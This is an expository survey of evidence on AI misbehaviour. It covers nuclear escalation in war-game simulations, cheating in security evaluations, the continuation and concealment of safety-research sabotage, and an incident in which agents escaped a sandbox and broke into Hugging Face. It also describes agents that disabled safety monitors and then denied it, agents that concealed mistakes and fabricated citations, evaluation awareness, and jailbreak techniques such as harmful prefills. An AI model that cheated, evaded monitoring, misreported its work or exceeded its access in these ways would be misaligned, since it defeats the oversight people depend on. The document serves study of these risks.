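Sycophancy tests reveal little about aggression, which researchers can study by putting a model in command of a country. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had the same model play all eight nations in a simulated world for 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models in the prompts that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. They ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one following an invasion and one following a cyberattack.

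Four of the five models had gone through some form of RLHF. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, was a version of GPT-4 without safety tuning or training to follow instructions. The table gives results for the neutral scenario. The escalation score is a weighted sum of each nation's actions, with weights from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

| Model | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
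|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |

GPT-4-Base made a nuclear attack in about 7% of its actions in all three scenarios, and GPT-4 never did. GPT-4-Base explained one such choice by saying, "We have it! Let's use it." We would expect this difference if safety training reduces extreme aggression, but the models also differed in other ways. GPT-4-Base had not learned to follow instructions, so it may have paid less attention to the role and its consequences. The researchers also left past actions out of its prompt to fit its shorter context window, although they report that prompt changes did not significantly affect the results.

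The average escalation score doesn't show most of the difference between the models. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Base, even though nuclear attacks made up over 30 times as large a share of GPT-4-Base's actions. The counts in the paper imply that GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions, and each action adds to the score. A developer who looked only at the average might conclude that safety training had no effect on aggression.

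RLHF did not make the models peaceful, either. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in roughly one of every 500 actions. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant extent over the 14 days in any scenario.

### Restraint under a deadline

Rivera and colleagues tested models from 2023. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne assigned each option a number for analysis. Nuclear threats and posturing started at 125,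 tactical nuclear use at 450 and threats of a strategic nuclear strike at 850, while all-out nuclear war was 1,000.

Nine of the 21 games had no explicit deadline. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline, so a player who was behind near the end faced certain defeat.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: median of the highest level reached in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: games in which it reached at least tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
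| GPT-5.2: wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: median of the highest level reached in each game | About 850 | About 850 |
| Claude Sonnet 4: wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually stopped short of using nuclear weapons even as it lost territory, and opponents learned that they could escalate safely. But it used nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. Claude typically threatened a strategic nuclear strike whether or not there was a deadline.

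GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. It reached that level twice, but only because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe one to represent accidents. In those turns, it had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) and an expanded nuclear campaign (725). Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and Claude never reached it.

Payne hypothesizes that RLHF gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not a prohibition, so the prospect of certain defeat could overcome its restraint. The odds formula allows for the same pattern if the deadline is treated as a context that makes escalation much more likely. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove RLHF was the cause.

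GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without a deadline may have been partly misjudgement, because it tended to underestimate its opponents in those games. The deadline games also had different storylines, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, and Payne notes that the design cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and story. Running the same scenario with and without a time limit would be a better test. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 21 games.

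The games also produced some evidence on deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 on the scale were more aggressive than it had announced. Bluffing is a normal part of such a game, though, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. The models may have been playing their parts, so it is hard to say how they would treat a user or a business rival.

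Evidence on aggression is more limited than evidence on deception. Both war-game studies gave the model a role that allowed it to use force, and neither measured how often agents threaten or coerce people in ordinary work. Tests of deception and rule-breaking are closer to the tasks companies give agents, and developers have begun to publish cases from their own systems.

### Cheating on security tests

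The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. In a typical task, the model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. The rules set out which systems it may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines how often models broke those rules. It defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, taken to reach the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit.

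AISI did not prompt the models to cheat. A separate language model read the complete record of each run, including the reasoning where it was available, and flagged attempts. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had identified. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI describes the rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures from AISI's chart:

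| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about three percentage points either way, assuming the runs are independent, so the differences among the OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. Common forms of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not targets, and probing the test software for the answer. AISI had set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

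AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge the action, they often described it as allowed. Some of these answers may be sincere, because the tasks told the models to hack some systems but not others, and a model could misread that boundary more easily than it could the limits in ordinary office work. AISI says the label "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. By the definitions used earlier, the cheating breached stated limits, but only some of the denials are likely to be deception.

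The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cheating cases, because it sets how much it reasons before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, so recognising a rule did not ensure that it complied.

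AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its rate of cheating. It infers that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect this rate. This is plausible and agrees with the experiments in which the reward determined whether a model learned to break rules. But five models from two developers are too few to show which part of training matters.

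### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help with safety research, and a model that sabotaged this work could make its successors less safe. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports tests of four Anthropic models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In 297 scenarios, the models acted as research agents inside an AI company. Some of the research threatened the tested model's continued operation, which might give it a reason to interfere.

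AISI found no case in which a model began sabotage unprompted. It then made the test harder by giving each model a task already under way. Another model had written the earlier steps, including reasoning and actions that showed intent to sabotage the research. The tested model could report and correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
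| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

In this test, three of the models did something they had never done unprompted. The mixture account by Wolf and colleagues predicts a change in this direction, because a record of sabotage in the text should make further sabotage more likely. The small rates suggest that the effect was weak in most cases. Opus 4.7's result may mean that its training had removed the tendency, or only that these histories did not bring it out.

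In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, the model reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless in its visible output. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview was so different. A model might continue the concealment simply because the history contains it, but that would not explain why the other models rarely did so.

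The situation is artificial, since an agent will seldom inherit a half-finished act of sabotage, though this could happen when one agent takes over from another on the same project. Evaluation awareness also casts doubt on the results, because all four models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use when AISI asked them to.

A model can also avoid sabotage by refusing to work. In an earlier round of these tests, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so they had the chance to sabotage the work, and the absence of unprompted sabotage is more informative for them.

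The ranking of the models depends on the kind of misconduct. Mythos Preview was the most likely to continue sabotage but had the lowest rate of cheating in the security tests. Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage but cheated in 9.1% of its security runs. A single score for how well training controls a model would hide this difference.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. The incident is therefore evidence about a highly capable model in a developer's laboratory, and only indirectly about finished products, although agents based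 on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, left messages for one another in an internal software service, and divided the work. They were mostly trying to find solutions to the test's tasks. They got into an outside company's systems and obtained login credentials and some private data.

OpenAI identified several contributing causes, two of which directly involve reinforcement learning. During a training run that contributed to the model, complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code, became more frequent. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have made the model more inclined to use similar techniques in the security test. Unauthorised communication also increased during the run. OpenAI believes it began as a generalisation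 from tasks in which agents were meant to work together. Both behaviours also appeared in the smaller training experiments.

Another cause was that many of the tasks were very hard and may have had no solution. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents had little chance of succeeding honestly and rarely gave up. AISI's most serious case of cheating also arose from an impossible task.

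Many of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it, so continuing did not raise their scores. Their behaviour followed from what they believed about the reward, which may differ from the reward the developer wrote.

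Agents based on the same model also behaved differently from one another. Some read the message board, noted that the attack was unethical and took no part. One agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this message as authorisation and continued, which resembles an indirect prompt injection.

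After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these security tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Those additions don't change the weights, which means that much of the control in the finished product comes from outside the weights. Anthropic similarly warned in 2025 that many findings from its own tests of OpenAI's models would not carry over to ChatGPT, because it had tested the models without the instructions and filters that ChatGPT can include.

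OpenAI has since begun to change its training. It is making more use of graders that assess how a model completed a task, and it rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Shen's penalty for rule-breaking had some success in a small model, but OpenAI had not yet shown that such training works at this scale.

### Later disclosures

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting misconduct by its models and published six cases from training and evaluation. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes them:

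- An unreleased research model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints and feel no obligation to be subservient. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* takes its title from OpenAI's description of these notes. OpenAI counted 27 instances.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself notes about concealing mistakes, including the instruction "Be transparent only if asked". OpenAI said this happened many times.
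- An agent looking for earnings figures for a California county used exposed login details without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up.
- An agent worked out an answer with code but had no web page to cite, as the task required. It uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. OpenAI found several such cases, the earliest from October 2025.
- Agents used an internal software store to exchange progress reports and requests for help.
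- Agents that had instructions to use only local files uploaded files to public websites so that other agents could read them.

The false citation closely resembles the forged return label in *AgentDecept*. It shows that agents also deceive in this way outside a simulated scenario that researchers designed to provoke it, but it does not show how often.

These six cases come from training or evaluation, so some of the models had not finished their safety training. Two more recent cases involve models already available to the public. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that a GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team on October 3. An employee had asked it not to send any messages about its task, and it applied this instruction to the alerts too. On October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitoring system while moving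 a program, then told the user that it had not disabled the system.

The agent that stopped the alerts may have read an instruction too broadly. The false statement in the other case is harder to excuse, though it could also have been a mistake. OpenAI said that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors*. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company had no satisfying explanation and was still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

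Such cases can go unnoticed or unpublished for a long time. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised the reporting framework in response. In October, it reported four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) says that OpenAI rated two of them critical but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

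### Why the rates and counts are hard to compare

AISI measured its cheating rates on security tasks with particular rules, so a developer could not use the 14.1% for GPT-5.4 to predict how often it would break a rule while booking travel. Even within security testing, the rate probably depends on how many tasks are impossible and on whether the model runs with the instructions and filters of a finished product. AISI also found no unprompted sabotage in its scenarios, but that result does not show what a model would do in research settings the scenarios do not cover.

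Incidents have the advantage that they happened in real systems, but they have no denominator. OpenAI found 27 instances of the notes about ignoring constraints. If these came from 1,000 runs, the rate would be 2.7%, while in 10 million runs it would be 0.00027%. The number of reported cases also depends on how hard the developer looks and how much it publishes:

reported cases = runs × rate of misconduct × share detected × share published

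The number of published incidents can rise even as misconduct falls. Suppose a company runs its agents a million times a year and one run in 10,000 involves serious misconduct, which makes 100 cases. If the company detects 10% of them and publishes all it detects, the public sees 10. The next year, better training halves the rate, leaving 50 cases, but better monitoring detects 60% of them, so the public sees 30.

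This could well happen at OpenAI, which now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the same reason, OpenAI's long list of disclosures does not show that its models behave worse than those of a company that publishes less.

Neither the tests nor the incident reports isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Even comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4-Base shows only the combined effect of everything done after pretraining. A better design would test saved versions of the same model from before and after each round of training, using the same scenarios and instructions.

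OpenAI's charts of its training run come closer to this, because they show cheating and unauthorised communication during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not described a matching run in which the graders caught the cheating. Without one, nobody can say how much of the July conduct came from the rewards and how much came from the impossible tasks, the reduced safeguards and the messages from other agents.

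## Looking inside models: is the tendency gone or only unexpressed?

Suppose two agents report every failed step honestly in every test. In the first agent, a failed step no longer triggers the computation that used to lead to concealment. In the second, a failed step still triggers it, but training added something that outweighs it. If that addition stops working, only the second agent will start to conceal failures. A tester might tell the agents apart by finding an input that disables the addition, but failing to find one proves little. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine the computation directly.

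### Probes, steering and comparison

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, and in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, each list has 1,024 of them. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect some property of the text, such as toxicity, from the activations. If x is the list of activations, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and estimates

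P(toxic) = σ(w · x + b)

where w · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but the model may not use that information. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the probe's vector w from the activations while the model is writing and checking whether the output changes. They can also compare the model's weights or activations before and after training to see what the training altered.

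### Toxic components that survived training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used all of these methods on GPT-2 medium. They used DPO to train the model to avoid toxic text. DPO is closely related to reinforcement learning, but it trains the model on a fixed set of texts rather than on the model's latest attempts.

Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key, which determines how strongly it responds to the current activations, and a value, which it adds to them when it responds. The researchers trained a toxicity probe that was 94% accurate, then looked for neurons whose values pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and DPO lowered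 it to 0.208.

After DPO, the toxic neurons' keys and values pointed in almost exactly the same directions as before. The neurons responded less because many tiny changes elsewhere in the network had shifted the activations away from the range that triggers them. Lee and colleagues then took seven toxic neurons, out of the model's roughly 98,000 neurons, and multiplied their keys by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO.

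Later work complicates what looks like a clear case of suppression. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each pre-DPO model, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity, which reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half moved toward toxicity and half away from it, with a net reduction.

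The toxic neurons therefore survive training, as Lee and colleagues found, but switching them off is only a small part of what training does. In Llama-3.1-8B, it accounts for about 3% of the change. The seven-neuron edit may have counteracted the effect of DPO without undoing it, because it added a strong push toward toxicity that might also have taken the original GPT-2 well above 0.453.

### Training that changes the first words of a reply

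Safety training can also affect the start of a reply more than the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared, token by token, how chat models and their base versions would continue each answer. The chat models differed greatly from their base versions over the first few tokens and much less after that.

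Refusals have standard openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to these requests. The base version gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A developer could therefore get most of the measured safety by teaching the model a few opening words. The arithmetic is simple:

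P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product, even if the second factor is close to one.

Reinforcement learning has a particular reason to stop at this point, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. The formula for the best possible policy points the same way. Once a reply has a given opening, the formula becomes

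p(continuation) ∝ p₀(continuation) × exp(r/β)

If every continuation of a harmful opening earns the same low reward, the last factor cancels and the trained model continues just as the reference model would. Rewarding recovery would change this, but only if training included such openings.

Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these together with ordinary instructions. The table shows how often attacks on the 330 requests succeeded.

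| Attack | Original chat model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Start the reply with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Start the reply with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Add a computer-optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Vary the settings for sampling replies | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness, as its win rate against a standard comparison model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The optimised strings still worked fairly often, so shallow training caused only part of the weakness.

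Deeper training gave less protection against changes to the weights. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the original chat model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. The deeper model was sometimes more resistant, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo its training. A separate method, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first five tokens of a reply, kept the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for standard fine-tuning. That helps a company offering fine-tuning as a service, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune without the limit.

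Later researchers have extended the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version of DPO that trains in stages. This version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, on average across three models. How shallow the effect is therefore depends on the training method.

It is less certain how far the finding applies to deceptive agents, because an agent can begin to conceal something at any step of a long run, whereas a refusal has a recognisable opening. An agent with the equivalent weakness would almost never forge a file, but would report a forged file as genuine once its history contained one. AISI tested for something similar using half-finished sabotage, and found that most models rarely continued it.

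### Features that control emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, applied these methods to broader misconduct. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break the model's activations down into 2.1 million features, only a few of which are active at once.

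The researchers measured each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They steered GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent. In ordinary text, the strongest of the ten is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others relate to sarcasm.

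Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Because bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, training on such advice would make the model act more like that character in other ways too.

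The account also fits reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a set of example answers, so the training probably drew on a pattern the model already had.

The feature also changed before the behavioural test detected any misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the test's misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the bad share reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the data.

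After a model was trained on insecure code, retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues also found that misaligned answers can return with a coding-style cue. Both results are reasons to doubt that such retraining removes the tendency.

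### Deception that rises with reward hacking

An appendix to the same paper describes a controlled experiment on deception. OpenAI trained two copies of a model in the o3-mini family on the same programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that missed changes to the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated.

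Both copies scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Wang and colleagues then asked them questions that required tools they did not have, and counted how often they confidently answered anyway. This "tool deception" rose during training with the weak grader and fell during training with the strict one. The same happened with sabotage of oversight, such as removing a safety check to make a program faster. A third measure, inventing facts about events after the model's training data ended, did not increase in the copy that cheated.

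Since the tasks were the same, the difference most likely came from the graders. The experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can reduce deception on questions that weren't used in training, provided the grader catches cheating. The test did not establish what the model knew about its tools, so some of the confident answers may have been careless rather than deliberate.

In a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on examples of similar cheating, the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model, although this version also scored 0% on the main test. They also found a feature that is active in conversations where one character lies to another. Steering GPT-4o with it increased tool deception.

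Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they knew what misconduct to look for, could produce it reliably, and compared models separated by only a brief round of training. Someone inspecting a finished product may have none of these advantages.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort measured rates of misconduct. Researchers can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning or in its activations. They can also show the model a transcript afterwards and ask whether it came from a test, as Souly and colleagues did. These methods measure different things, because a model may be able to recognise a test without doing so at the time, or may recognise it without writing this down.

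OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) shows how such awareness can arise. "Metagaming" is unprompted reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. The researchers examined part of o3's reinforcement learning for general capabilities, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests that o3 identified as tests in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this training included no alignment tasks. When asked afterwards, the model was not significantly better at telling tests from real use. Training had apparently changed how often it thought about tests more than its ability to recognise them.

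Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a test of whether the model would falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the late stage of capabilities training and the released o3, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI says the lower figures for falsified logs may mean that the model learned to act well for good reasons, or that it learned to stop writing its metagaming down.

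*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative test of whether models cheat less when told they are being evaluated. Two Anthropic models attempted a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

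Other researchers have used steering to reduce models' awareness of being tested. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some misconduct, especially cooperation with harmful instructions from a developer, but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that considering whether it is being tested may help it spot attempts at misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. When OpenAI steered o3 in a similar way, the results were inconsistent. In some tests, misconduct disappeared whether the steering was meant to increase or decrease awareness, so the steering evidently did not isolate the effect of awareness.

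Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respect warnings. All six did worse in the test than in roughly matched real coding work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed what the test was measuring. When they instead guessed that it was measuring resistance to planted instructions, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because ignoring the warning then seemed right.

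The size of the error depends on both how often the model is aware and how much awareness changes its conduct. If a model that is aware behaves the same way in a test as in real use, and likewise for one that is unaware, then

test rate − real rate = (awareness in tests − awareness in real use) × (misconduct when aware − misconduct when unaware)

As a made-up example, suppose a model believes it is being tested in 70% of tests and 10% of real runs, and misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes this and 30% of the time when it doesn't. It would then misbehave in 12.5% of tests and 27.5% of real runs, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the belief did not affect its behaviour, the gap would be zero even if the model recognised every test.

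Developers publish more about how often models show awareness of being tested than about how that awareness affects their behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that 43% of audit transcripts contained internal signs of test awareness linked to a specific choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card has little information on whether these choices made the model's conduct better or worse, or by how much.

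Measures of evaluation awareness can also disagree. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that the model more often mentioned being tested than its recent predecessors did, while an automated audit suggested the opposite. Written reasoning may also become less informative. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

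### Telling knowledge from disposition

A model needs a concept of deception in order to avoid deceiving, so finding that concept in a model after training doesn't show that it still tends to deceive. For example, an agent that checks its report for misleading claims has to represent what a misleading claim is, so a probe for deception could respond strongly while the agent is correcting itself.

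A model that recognises harm may refuse or act anyway. In Yong and Bach's experiments, strengthening the pattern for perceived harm made a model refuse more often. But *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that models retrained by reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests still recognised those requests as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of this recognition grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. Anthropic says in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user while internally aware that they are transgressive.

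Steering does not settle the matter either, because any model that understands lying might lie if researchers amplify the right pattern enough. As with retraining, a fairer test is whether the trained model needs less amplification than a similar model that never had the tendency. Researchers could also record activations when a step fails during an agent's ordinary work. If a pattern appears before false reports but not honest ones, and removing it at that moment makes the agent report honestly, the pattern is probably part of a working tendency to deceive and not just knowledge of deception.

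Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, instead change what a model believes and test whether its behaviour changes to match. They make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of synthetic documents. One copy learns that graders reward a certain coding style while the developer prefers the opposite style, and the other learns the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses that style than the second. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference.

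Setting the grader's preference against the developer's matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume everyone shared it. The researchers checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. In a version of GPT-OSS 120B trained to exploit graders, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. They also trained other copies to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please.

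They then applied it to o3 at several points in its capabilities training, and the grader gap tended to grow as training went on, including in tests of honesty. In one of these tests, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, which it then needed to finish the task. Late in training, whether it kept the promise depended much more than earlier on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion. A test with falsified reports gave a similar result.

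This is stronger evidence of a disposition than a probe could give, because it shows what the model's behavior depends on. But the validation used coding style, which is very different from deception, and the versions of o3 had not yet undergone safety training. Repeating the measurement before and after safety training would show whether the training makes honesty less dependent on expected reward or only teaches the model that graders reward honesty.

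## How often jailbreaks succeed, and what the rate measures

A jailbreak success rate of 40% could mean that an attacker sent one prompt for each of 100 forbidden requests and got 40 harmful answers. It could also mean that a team of specialists spent a week on each request and succeeded on 40 of them. A model with the second result is much harder to jailbreak, although the rate is the same.

### How testers build a jailbreak test

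A jailbreak test needs a set of forbidden tasks, an attacker with a stated budget, a judge that decides which attempts succeeded, and a rule for turning those decisions into a rate. The budget may be a number of attempts, hours of work or a sum of money. The judge has to check the content of the model's answer as well as whether it refused, since a jailbroken model may comply but give a useless answer. The tester should also request each task without a jailbreak, because tasks the model would have done anyway shouldn't count as jailbreak successes.

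A jailbreak success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. Some testers instead look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, and report how much effort it took to find one.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind for agents. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, and 440 tasks including variants. In one task, the agent has to find a forger and order a fake passport by email. The tools are simulated, so nobody receives the email. A program awards points for steps such as writing to the right address, and a language model judges only narrow questions, such as whether the email asks for the passport. Each task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, to measure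 how well the agent works when it has no reason to refuse.

The researchers adapted a jailbreak template from earlier attacks on chatbots, tuned it mainly on a single example, and used it once per task. The harm score in the table is the average share of points the agent earned on the harmful tasks.

| Model | Harm score, no jailbreak | Refusals, no jailbreak | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, jailbreak |
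|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
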